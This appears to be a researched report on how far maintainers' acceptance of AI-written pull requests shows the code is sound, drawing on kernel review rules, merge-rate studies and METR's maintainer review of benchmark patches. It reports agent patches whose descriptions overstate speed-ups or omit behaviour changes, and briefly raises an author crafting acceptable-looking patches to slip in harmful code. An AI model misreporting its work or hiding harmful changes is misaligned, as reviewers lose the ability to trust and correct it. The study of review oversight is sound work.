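# Expert acceptance of AI-written code as evidence that it can be trusted

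## What does an expert's acceptance of a patch mean?

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change to a program, called a patch, before it goes in. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, a patch usually arrives as a pull request, which bundles the changed lines with a description of what they do and why. The reviewer may ask for alterations, then either merges the pull request, which makes the patch part of the project, or closes it without merging. For most of the history of code review, both the author and the reviewer were people.

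AI coding agents have changed who writes code. These programs, built on language models, can read a codebase, edit files and run commands without a person typing each step. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026 at Anthropic, the company that makes it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The figure counts only lines merged to production, leaving out scripts and experiments, and the company considers it conservative because its method of tracing authorship has gaps. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Engineers at Anthropic now spend much of their time directing and reviewing, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

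People may treat an expert's acceptance of a patch as evidence that the code is good, and repeated acceptance of an agent's patches as evidence that the agent is good too. The strength of that evidence depends on what the experts did before accepting the code and how often experts accept bad code.

### One patch, from request to merge

*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a single AI-written pull request to Google's Agent Development Kit, an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit had about 205,000 lines of code in nearly 800 files. The team asked Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's models, to make the toolkit add no noticeable delay to any agent. The model had to leave the toolkit's public interface as it was and back each change with an automated test, which runs the code and compares its behaviour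 with what the developers expect. The project already had nearly 17,000 such tests.

The first attempt lasted about two hours. The agent found real bottlenecks but lacked information about how the team worked. It subtly altered a public data format, ran only 216 of the tests, and left its timings out of the pull request's description. For the second attempt, the team put its own guidelines into the repository, asked for a pull request that the maintainers "would approve", and told the agent not to merge it. The agent ran for 11 hours overnight. It read 12 guideline files, timed four sample workloads before changing the code, caught a bug in its own work three minutes before the end, and reran all 16,892 tests. Its pull request contained six optimisations across 32 files.

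A reviewer reads a patch and comments on it, while a maintainer has the authority to accept or refuse it. On many projects one person does both jobs. People then rejected four of the six optimisations and shipped two. One stopped the toolkit from copying an entire conversation history when the caller wanted only part of it, and the other delayed loading heavy packages until they were needed. Preparing a long session now takes about 40% less time, and a cold import of the package is 21% faster.

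Google published this account to launch a model, so it is a showcase and probably a poor guide to the typical pull request. All six optimisations had been through the same test run, but the reviewers refused most of them, so they were applying some standard that the tests did not contain. They accepted a selection from the agent's work, which also drew on code from the first attempt. Anyone who later counts this as "an AI pull request that got merged" leaves out both the reviewers' refusals and how the merged code was put together.

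Large studies have to count acceptance in roughly the way *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does, classing a pull request as merged if GitHub holds a merge time for it. GitHub records that time whether a maintainer spent an afternoon on the patch or merged it unread. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that most AI-generated pull requests receive no human review. The reviewer may also be another AI agent, which *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) calls closed-loop AI review. It is therefore worth checking that an expert accepted the patch before asking what that acceptance shows.

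### What an approval asserts

Many projects never write down what a competent person who has read a patch claims by approving it. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, do so in *Submitting patches*, part of the kernel's documentation. People attach short tags to a kernel patch to record their part in it, and what they commit to depends on the tag. Someone who wrote or passed on the patch adds "Signed-off-by" to certify that they have the right to submit it under the project's licence, a legal claim that has little to do with quality. "Tested-by" records that the named person tested the patch successfully in some environment. "Acked-by" is a looser mark of approval, often from the maintainer of the affected code, and it may cover only the part of the patch that touches that maintainer's area.

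"Reviewed-by" is the tag closest to what outsiders mean by expert approval, and it comes with a formal statement. The reviewer affirms that they have carried out a technical review to judge whether the patch is appropriate and ready for the kernel, have passed any problems or questions back to the submitter, and are satisfied with the response. They also affirm that they believe the patch is a worthwhile change and "free of known issues which would argue against its inclusion". They believe the patch is sound but, unless they explicitly state otherwise, give no warranty that it will achieve its purpose or "function properly in any given situation".

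The tag rules out only known issues, so a reviewer who reads a patch carefully, misses a serious flaw and adds the tag has said nothing false. The kernel developers describe the tag as a statement of opinion. They give it more weight when it comes from someone known to understand the subject and review thoroughly, and they expect the patch's author to drop it if the patch later changes substantially.

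AI authorship has not changed the wording, but it has added a duty for the person who submits the patch. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" tag. The human submitter must review all the generated code, sign off personally and take full responsibility for the contribution. If nobody could build or test a fix, the submitter must say so openly, because maintainers were losing too much time to unverified reports and untested fixes. These rules ensure that a person is accountable for the patch, but they make a flaw less likely only if that person reviews the code well.

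### Four things people infer from it

An approval is formally a modest claim, but people usually infer more from it. They might draw at least four separate conclusions, which an approval supports to very different degrees.

An expert's acceptance of a patch could mean that the patch does what its description promises. A reviewer can get decent evidence for this by reading the code, running it and looking at the test results. But the kernel's reviewers decline to guarantee it, since a patch that works on one machine with one set of inputs may fail on another.

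Acceptance could also mean that the patch has no hidden flaw, which is a much stronger claim than that it works. A single demonstration can show that a feature works, but no demonstration can show that nothing goes wrong under any input, including the inputs an attacker would pick. A patch can do its job perfectly and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use to cause harm. A reviewer may check everything the patch's description mentions and still miss it.

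People may also conclude that the patch fits the project, meaning that the maintainers want the change, it follows their conventions, and they are willing to maintain it. Acceptance is better evidence of fit than of anything else, because the maintainers decide what their project needs. The agent's first attempt at Google's toolkit did not fit well enough, although its speed gains were real. Maintainers can also welcome a patch that is tidy, conventional and badly needed but incorrect.

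The last of the four conclusions is that the author is trustworthy, so the next patch deserves less scrutiny. This conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence, because it moves from particular pieces of code to whatever produced them. Human help makes acceptance harder to interpret as evidence about an AI author. *Merged, Not Measured* summarises work by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that most pull requests written with the agent Claude Code were merged, but nearly half only after human revision. The same paper cites a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests in which an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised acceptance more than the presence of tests did. If maintainers accept a patch partly because they already trust its author, its acceptance is little new evidence that the author deserves that trust. An author who meant to slip something harmful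 into a project would also take care to write patches that get accepted.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) similarly concludes, from a manual inspection of 717 AI-written pull requests, that outcomes alone are not enough to judge how well an agent performs, because they also depend on each project's habits and the amount of human help.

### Acceptance as a diagnostic test

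We can draw more exact conclusions about working code and hidden flaws by treating the reviewer as a doctor treats a blood test. When the test comes back clear, the chance that the patient is still ill depends on how often the test misses the illness, how often it gives a false alarm, and how common the illness is among the people tested.

For code review, the matching quantities are these:

- The miss rate is the share of flawed patches that the reviewer accepts.
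- The wrongful rejection rate is the share of sound patches that the reviewer turns away.
- The base rate is the share of submitted patches that are flawed before anyone reviews them.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that an accepted patch is flawed:

P(flawed given accepted) = (base rate × miss rate) ÷ (base rate × miss rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − wrongful rejection rate))

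The top of the fraction is the flawed patches that get through. The bottom is everything that gets through, flawed and sound together.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 patches, 100 are flawed, a base rate of 10%. An expert reviewer accepts half of the flawed patches and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. The reviewer therefore accepts 50 flawed patches and 720 sound ones, so about 6.5% of the 770 accepted patches are flawed. The expert's approval lowers the chance that a patch is flawed from 10% to about 6.5%, a much smaller drop than most people would expect from "an expert checked it".

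Acceptance multiplies the odds of a flaw by the miss rate divided by the share of sound patches that the reviewer accepts. Here that factor is 50% divided by 80%, or 0.625, which lowers the odds from 1:9 (100 flawed patches against 900 sound ones) to about 1:14. The closer the factor is to 1, the weaker the approval is as evidence. If the reviewer missed only 10% of flaws, with the other numbers unchanged, the chance of a flaw in an accepted patch would fall to about 1.4%. Greater strictness helps only if it falls more heavily on flawed patches than on sound ones. If the reviewer still missed half of the flawed patches but also rejected half of the sound ones, the factor would be 1 and approval would carry no information.

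The base rate of flawed patches matters just as much, and it depends on the author's work rather than on the reviewer. If the original reviewer gets a batch in which 30% of patches are flawed, the chance that an accepted patch is flawed rises to about 21%, so the same reviewer's acceptance is weaker evidence when the code is worse.

The 50% miss rate in the example is made up. Measuring the real rate takes experiments in which someone other than the reviewer knows where the flaws are. A second reviewer can lower the rate to the extent that the two overlook different things. The rate also depends on the kind of flaw. An experienced maintainer may miss very few breaches of the project's conventions but many vulnerabilities that appear only under unusual input, so a low miss rate for the first kind is no evidence of a low one for the second.

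### Why the acceptance rate does not help

The acceptance rate, the share of submitted patches that reviewers accept, is the easiest number to get. A high rate is not necessarily good news about the code, because the rate depends on three unknown numbers, and very different combinations of them can produce the same result. The acceptance rate is 77% in the example and in all four of the invented cases below.

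| Case | Base rate | Miss rate | Wrongful rejection rate | Flawed share of accepted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect reviewer | 23% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reviewer in the example | 10% | 50% | 20% | 6.5% |
| A lenient reviewer, worse code | 40% | 50% | 5% | 26% |
| Acceptance at random, worse code | 40% | 77% | 23% | 40% |

Someone who knows only that an agent's acceptance rate is 77% cannot tell whether none of the accepted code is flawed or 40% of it is. If the rate rises to 90%, the agent may be writing better patches, or its reviewers may have stopped reading them closely.

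A low acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret, because many patches are rejected for reasons unrelated to their quality. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected AI-written pull requests by hand according to why they failed. In the largest group, no human had meaningfully engaged with the pull request before it closed, often after long inactivity. Another 188, or 31%, failed for reasons to do with the pull request itself, for instance because newer work had replaced it or because it was a trial run marked in its title as not to be merged. Rejections often come without a stated reason. Hindi and colleagues, cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that most rejected AI pull requests closed without any inline review comments.

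Neglect of this kind can lower the acceptance rate without changing how likely an accepted patch is to be sound. Suppose that in the example half of all patches, flawed and sound alike, expire before anyone opens them. The acceptance rate drops from 77% to 38.5%, which makes the author look much worse. But the reviewer now accepts 25 flawed patches and 360 sound ones, so the flawed share of accepted patches is still 6.5%. Measuring the three quantities separately requires finding out which patches were flawed, among the rejected as well as the accepted, by some means other than the reviewer's verdict.

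## What decides whether an AI-written patch is accepted?

Most of what researchers know about what happens to AI-written pull requests comes from one collection, AIDev. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) reports that it began in July 2025 with 456,535 pull requests. The version described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) holds 932,791, from 116,211 repositories and five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that the collectors recognise an agent's work by traces such as a bot account or a label. The collection therefore omits AI-written code that a person submits without any such trace.

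Most studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like. These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). A later release runs to October 2025 and adds a sixth agent, Google Jules. Current agents are much stronger, so the merge rates are a poor guide to them. The habits of the people who merge pull requests explain a good deal of the results and have probably changed more slowly.

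*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* reports that people had merged 71.5% of the pull requests in the subset by the time of collection. The rate was 83% for Codex, 65% for Cursor, 59% for Claude Code, 54% for Devin and 43% for Copilot. Codex wrote almost two thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex's. The rate was also higher for documentation changes (84%) than for bug fixes (64%) or performance improvements (55%). Merged patches tended to be smaller, and each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge.

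Part of the gap between agents arises because these rates count pull requests that are still open as unmerged. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, counted open and closed pull requests separately for the subset's 8,106 bug fixes. Projects had merged 65.0%, closed 26.1% without merging and left 8.9% open. Almost 22% of Copilot's fixes were still open, compared with 4% of Codex's. Excluding open pull requests raises Copilot's merge rate from 42% to 54%, but Codex's only from 82% to 85%.

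### Who presses the merge button

Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually open a pull request under the account of the person running them, the operator. Copilot, Devin and Jules open theirs from a bot account. This difference affects who merges the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 1,262 patches from AIDev's later release that the six agents wrote to make software faster. Among the merged patches, operators had merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. For Copilot, Devin and Jules, someone other than the pull request's author had to merge the patch.

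An operator who merges a patch they asked for is approving the result of their own request. Of 306 performance fixes that operators merged themselves, they merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those have no human comments. In one case, the owner of an audio library opened a 19-line Codex patch and merged it four minutes later. The patch was supposed to save a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not recompute it, but it never stored the value it later checked for, so the library kept recomputing the data.

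Independent review is less common for AI-written code across a wider range of tasks. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the pull request's author was the only human reviewer for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. A single person other than the author reviewed 4.6% of agent pull requests and 18.7% of human ones.

In *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, Raida and Hou (2026) studied 25,264 pull requests by Copilot, Codex and Claude Code from May to July 2025. They found that one developer typically both reviewed and modified the agent's work. This was the case for 78.9% of the pull requests, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*. Raida told the outlet that projects merged 81.2% of pull requests with a single reviewer and 80.3% of those that several people handled.

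Extra reviewers may make a difference even if the acceptance rates for single reviewers and groups don't show it. Single reviewers mostly handled new features, while groups mostly handled bug fixes, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Even with identical work, a second reviewer could change which patches are accepted without changing how many.

### The same authors, with and without an agent

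Comparisons between agents and humans are also hard to interpret because different people submit the patches. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the main factor in whether a pull request was accepted, for both human-written and AI-written code.

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for pull requests from late February to the end of April 2025 whose descriptions said that Claude Code had generated them. They matched each of 567 such pull requests, from 157 projects, with one that the same author had submitted to the same project without the agent. Some of the human pull requests dated back to April 2024 because there were not enough recent ones.

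When the same people submitted both kinds of pull request, projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code ones and 91.0% of the human ones, a gap of only about seven percentage points. The typical merge took a little over an hour in both groups.

The study also reports that 54.9% of the merged Claude Code pull requests went in unchanged, meaning that they contained a single commit (one saved set of changes). Any later commit counts as a revision, whoever wrote it. The figure for human pull requests was 58.5%. Since human patches are revised about as often, we can conclude little about AI in particular from the fact that nearly half of the agent's patches needed more work.

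Matching on the author does not control for the author's choices. These developers decided which tasks to give Claude Code and which of its results to submit. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) gives some idea of how much such involvement could matter. The merge rate was about 48% when an agent had both written and committed the code, 64% when a human had committed an agent's draft, and 82% when a human was recorded in both roles. The human may have improved the patch or put their name only to patches they already liked, and the merge rate does not show which.

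### Reading the decisions by hand

Outcome statistics don't show why a patch was accepted or rejected, so several teams have read pull requests one at a time. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* started with 11,048 closed pull requests from repositories with at least 500 stars, removed 1,249 that had no human comments, and sampled 717 of the rest, 353 rejected and 364 merged. Two people independently classified each one using the comments, test results and later commits, and they agreed almost every time.

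Of the 353 rejections, 126 (35.7%) showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's remark that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) involved the project's workflow, for example because somebody had already made the same change or the pull request had gone stale. For the remaining 117 (33.1%), the researchers could not find out why the project had rejected the patch.

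Of the 364 merged pull requests, 288 (79.1%) showed no sign that the agent revised its work after feedback or that a reviewer corrected it. The agent revised its work after feedback in 28 cases, a reviewer added commits before merging in another 28, and the remaining 20 had too little evidence to classify. Reviewers visibly shaped 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only one of Codex's 167, which is consistent with the difference in who merges each agent's pull requests.

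Other teams have sorted rejections in the same way, with strikingly different results.

| Study | Rejections examined | Fault in the code | No reason or no human engagement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alam and colleagues | 326 bug fixes | 39% | 9% |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 353 of all kinds | 36% | 33% |
| *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* | 600 of all kinds | 22% | 38% |
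| *Merged, Not Measured* | 480 performance fixes | 8% | 61% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 by Claude Code | 4% | 64% |

The categories do not match exactly, and the samples differ in agents and tasks. Much of the spread between the studies probably comes from how willing the researchers were to infer a reason that nobody had written down. Alam and colleagues spent about 100 hours examining code changes and following links to related issues, and could explain most closures. The largest group, 22%, was fixes for bugs that another pull request had already resolved. Another 18% were test failures, and 15% were incorrect or incomplete fixes. In the two studies that found the fewest faults, most rejections had no stated reason, and some of those patches may well have been faulty.

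Even by the highest estimate, fewer than half of rejected patches had an identified fault in the code, so researchers who count every rejection as a failure will underrate the agent.

### What silence can and cannot show

The patches in the 79.1% of merges without visible feedback or correction may still have been checked. A careful review that finds nothing wrong may leave no trace on GitHub except the merge itself. An operator may also have read the code while the agent was writing it, before any pull request existed, so even a patch merged after four minutes may have been read.

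*Pomona* (2026) reports on Bloomberg's use of an agent that submits small code-quality improvements. Over three months, the first team to use it accepted 32 of the agent's 39 pull requests. Human review was mandatory, but 25 of the 32 drew no comment or other interaction beyond that review. The tasks were small, so reviewers may have had little to say.

Human-written code also often receives no review comments. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no inline review comments, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

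A comment on a patch also doesn't prove that a person read it. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that in crewAI, an open-source project for building AI agents, 220 of 283 pull requests from AI agents had a comment from a maintainer's account stating that a crew of AI agents had done the review. On 162 of those 220, it was the only comment from anyone other than the author.

Estimates of how often humans look at AI-written code depend heavily on the definition and the projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma et al., 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of the pull requests in AIDev's popular subset. Agents alone had reviewed another 22.6%, and 15.9% showed any human participation. Review is much more common in open-source repositories for AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that someone other than the author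 formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 closed AI-written pull requests to popular Python projects. None had any discussion, so the researchers looked in the code itself for reasons why patches were accepted or rejected. The projects had merged 94% of the pull requests. The researchers ran three standard analysis tools on the project before and after each change, merging the rejected patches on their own copies. The tools measured the code's complexity, counted quality problems such as duplicated code, and looked for known vulnerability patterns.

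About 37% of the patches made the project more complex and 31% added to its quality problems. The number of detected vulnerabilities stayed the same for 98.5% of patches, but this doesn't show that those patches were safe, because the tool detects only known patterns. Hasan and colleagues conclude that accepted and rejected patches look too similar for these measures to explain the decisions. That seems slightly too strong. Codex wrote 4,557 of the 4,762 patches, and among those, 47% of the rejected ones added quality problems, compared with 30% of the accepted ones. The gap in complexity is similar. A person or an automated check may have been screening the code, although rejected patches may simply have been larger.

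### The repository's record

Performance fixes are a good test of what maintainers look at, because it is easy to claim that a program has become faster, but only measurement can show it. Ordinary tests can show that the program still gives the right answers. *Merged, Not Measured* examined which features of such fixes were associated with acceptance. Projects had decided on 1,105 of the 1,262 fixes and merged 57% of those 1,105.

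The best predictor of acceptance was the share of earlier AI-written pull requests that the repository had merged. Projects accepted 33% of fixes where that share was 40% or less, 57% where it was above 40% and up to 90%, and 84% where it was higher. Acceptance also varied with the agent's record in the repository. It was 37% for agents new to the repository and 70% for those with at least 20 merged pull requests there.

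Evidence that a fix worked made no detectable difference to whether it was accepted. The pull request's text included a measurement for 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones. Across all the fixes, 11% included a performance test or benchmark, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections.

The researchers re-ran 30 performance fixes that maintainers had merged, timing the old and new versions at three workload sizes. Eighteen delivered an improvement, three were faster but by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The tests that came with the fixes would seldom have revealed a missing speed-up, since in 17 of the 28 cases where they could run on the old code, they passed there too. The researchers chose fixes that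 they could build and time in isolation, so the failure rate may not hold for performance fixes in general. But the results do show that maintainers can merge a patch without anyone having established its central claim.

The content of the patch still mattered somewhat. Merged fixes more often replaced existing code, while rejected ones tended to add new code on top of it. The researchers also gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pairing a merged patch with a rejected one by the same agent in the same repository. Without seeing the outcomes, the model chose the merged patch in 33 pairs. Some outcomes may have been in its training data, and some merged patches may have improved during review. But the result suggests that a careful reader could see a difference, and some maintainers presumably did.

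A repository's record of merging AI-written pull requests could predict acceptance because its maintainers have learned which agents to trust, because they are lenient, or because one operator keeps merging their own agent's work. The last explanation must account for much of the acceptance in repositories with the highest merge rates. In repositories that merged more than 91% of their other AI-written pull requests, 96% of Codex's fixes were accepted, and 97% of those merges had no third-party review.

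The same researchers compared agents with humans in five projects that had many pull requests from both. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's, and 80% of the humans'. When a third party had approved the pull request, the rates were almost the same, at 95% for agents and 96% for humans. Much of the gap came from pull requests that nobody else had approved. Of these, 61% of the humans' were merged, usually by the author, compared with 12% of the agents'. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the overall rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans.

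The same code change can fail when an AI proposes it and succeed when a human does, as two pull requests to crewAI show. The AI agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. The request received an AI-generated review two minutes later but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and the author merged it seven minutes after that. A single pair cannot show whether AI authorship put the reviewers off or whether the human knew whom to ask.

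### What reviewers say when they do comment

Review comments show more directly what people check. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (October 2026) covers 92,042 human comments on AI-written pull requests in 2,034 repositories, from December 2024 through September 2026. A program looked up the names in each comment to see whether the reviewer was referring to existing code that the patch had not touched. In one typical comment, the reviewer only told the agent to use a particular helper function that already existed in another file.

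Such references appeared in 6.5% of comments. The true share is probably higher, because the program found only about 59% of those on agents' pull requests in a validation sample. They were more common in larger projects, with the odds rising by about a third for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. The pattern was nearly the same in reviews of human pull requests in the same projects, so there is no strong evidence that agents need this kind of guidance more than people do.

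The reviewers who wrote these comments know things about the project that the patch does not show. Their approval is therefore better evidence that a patch fits the project than approval from someone who checked only the changed lines. But the study covers only pull requests that received comments, so its sample is limited to the more attentive reviews.

Responding to reviewers' comments also seems to matter more than persistence. In a close reading of 60 AI-written pull requests, *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that extra commits or tests did not lead to a merge unless they addressed the reviewer's concerns.

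### What an acceptance rate measures

An agent's acceptance rate depends on which of its patches reach a project. Suppose that an agent attempts 100 tasks and does 50 of them well, and that maintainers merge exactly the good patches. If every attempt becomes a pull request, the acceptance rate is 50%. If an operator reviews the results first and discards 40 of the 50 bad ones, maintainers merge 50 out of 60, and the rate rises to 83% even though the agent is no better.

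Coding agents differ in whether reviewers see their failed attempts. A maintainer can assign a task to Copilot, which then opens the pull request itself, so its failures are public. Someone running Claude Code can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. This filtering improves the submitted code, so reviewers face a lower base rate of flaws. But the improvement is partly due to the operator, and an agent working without one would not keep the same acceptance rate.

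The acceptance rate also depends on where the patches go and how old pull requests get closed. Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without activity, and these are recorded as rejections. Of the 145 performance fixes by Devin that were recorded as accepted or rejected, 37 were closed this way. Excluding them raises Devin's acceptance rate from 30% to 41%.

An acceptance rate measures how often a particular group of people merged the patches that reached them, under their own rules and during a certain period. If one project's merge rate for an agent rises while the operators, tasks and review rules stay the same, the agent is probably producing more of what that project wants. Comparing merge rates for agents across different projects is much less informative. To find out whether the merged code is correct, researchers have to test it, track it after the merge, or ask maintainers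 to judge patches without knowing who wrote them.

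## Do maintainers and automated tests agree on which AI patches are good?

AI developers mostly measure their models' coding ability with automated tests, which are easy to rerun and need no human judge. From August 2024 until early 2026, the usual benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a real case in which someone reported a fault or asked for a feature, and the project merged a developer's patch for it. The AI agent is given the original report and the code from before that patch, but not the tests used to grade its work. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once a patch solves the problem, while others check that the patch has not broken anything else.

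In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of whether maintainers would merge AI patches that pass automated tests. In a smaller study the previous August, METR (2025) had compared automatic scoring with its own staff's reading of the code. On 18 tasks from two large projects, the agents' code often worked but was hard to use without changes because of inadequate tests, bad formatting or poor general quality. METR warned readers not to take the exact numbers too seriously because there were so few tasks.

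### Four maintainers, and no names on the patches

For the larger study, METR recruited four active maintainers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). Of the benchmark's 500 problems, 95 come from these projects.

The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only for a side check. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had originally merged.

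METR uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project on GitHub, restored to its state at the time of the original problem. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches but not which ones. Concealing this was sensible because, in a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI-written cleanup of existing code than a human one when both had passed automated checks, while 21 were more willing. A maintainer might still have identified the author by remembering a patch from the project's history or recognising an AI model's style.

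METR asked the maintainers to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. They were to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any. They also had to work without the project's automated checks, which no longer ran on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, giving the main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

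### The gap, before and after correction

The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human patches (68%), even though their projects had already merged all of them. If maintainers reject about a third of patches that were good enough to merge, an agent's raw merge rate understates the quality of its work, so METR divided each agent's rate by 68%. For example, an agent with a 34% merge rate gets a corrected score of 50%. The test scores needed no correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

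Averaged over the five models, the share of problems solved was 34.9 percentage points lower by the maintainers' verdict than by the tests, or 24.2 points lower after the correction. Together, these gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' attempts and the maintainers merged about 23%, which the correction raises to 33%. The uncorrected results divide roughly as follows.

| Share of all the agents' attempts | Maintainer merges | Maintainer refuses |
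|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 23% | 35% |
| Fails the tests | 0% (assumed) | 42% (assumed) |

METR's summary is that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the correction, but the averages above give a share closer to 42%.

The correction is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty from this small sample. The true acceptance rate for such human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between about 15 and 29 points. There is little doubt that a gap exists, though its size is uncertain.

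The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the pytest figure may reflect the project's high standards or one demanding reviewer.

### Why the maintainers refused

The maintainers sorted their refusals into three main kinds. Some patches contained bugs or did not properly solve the problem, others solved it but broke something else, and the rest had poor code quality, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. METR shows the proportions only in a chart, but The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes its report as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. The maintainers therefore rejected some patches for failing at their main job, not just for poor style, even though those patches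 had passed every test.

The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also flagged more functional errors in its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 was clearly weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

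Maintainers' objections to minor details in nearly finished patches explain only part of the gap between their judgments and the test results. METR checked this by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard. Before any correction, the agents still scored 23.8 points lower by this measure than by the tests.

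METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These estimates are shaky because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate. The evidence that maintainers' scores were improving more slowly than test scores is even weaker, and it largely disappears if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

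### How fair the comparison was

The agents had one attempt at each problem and could not respond to reviewers. The human patches were final versions, including any revisions the original reviewers had requested. Contributors to an ordinary project can usually discuss and revise a patch after a request for changes, and many of the rejected AI patches might have become acceptable after another round. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it warns against using the study to compare AI with people.

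METR's setup favoured the agents in some ways. It deleted stray debugging files from their patches and told the maintainers to ignore the lack of tests, though many projects would have required tests. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the agents, and its newest model dates from September 2025. Joel Becker, one of its four authors, does not think it shows that agents are useless. According to The Decoder, he argues that even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

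### What the 68% means for a single verdict

Current maintainers requested changes to fifteen patches that their own projects had once merged. Some of these reversals must be mistakes, either because the original reviewer missed a problem or because the new one saw a problem that was not there. Others are probably matters of taste, because competent maintainers can prefer different designs for the same fix. A patch that followed a project's conventions several years ago may also not follow them now. The new reviewers also lacked the automated checks that a project would normally have.

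METR's data cannot separate these causes. But in their progress ratings, the maintainers put the human patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, so most of the refusals were probably about finishing touches rather than serious faults.

A single refusal is thus weak evidence that a patch is bad. The 68% acceptance rate doesn't show how often two current maintainers would agree with each other. Two maintainers reviewing the same human patches would disagree on about 44% of them (2 × 0.68 × 0.32) if each refusal were pure chance, but on none if every refusal came from new standards that all the maintainers share. METR could have measured agreement between its two scikit-learn maintainers, but it randomly assigned each patch to only one of them.

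*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found only two studies of agreement among reviewers. They suggested that experienced reviewers agree with one another more than inexperienced ones do.

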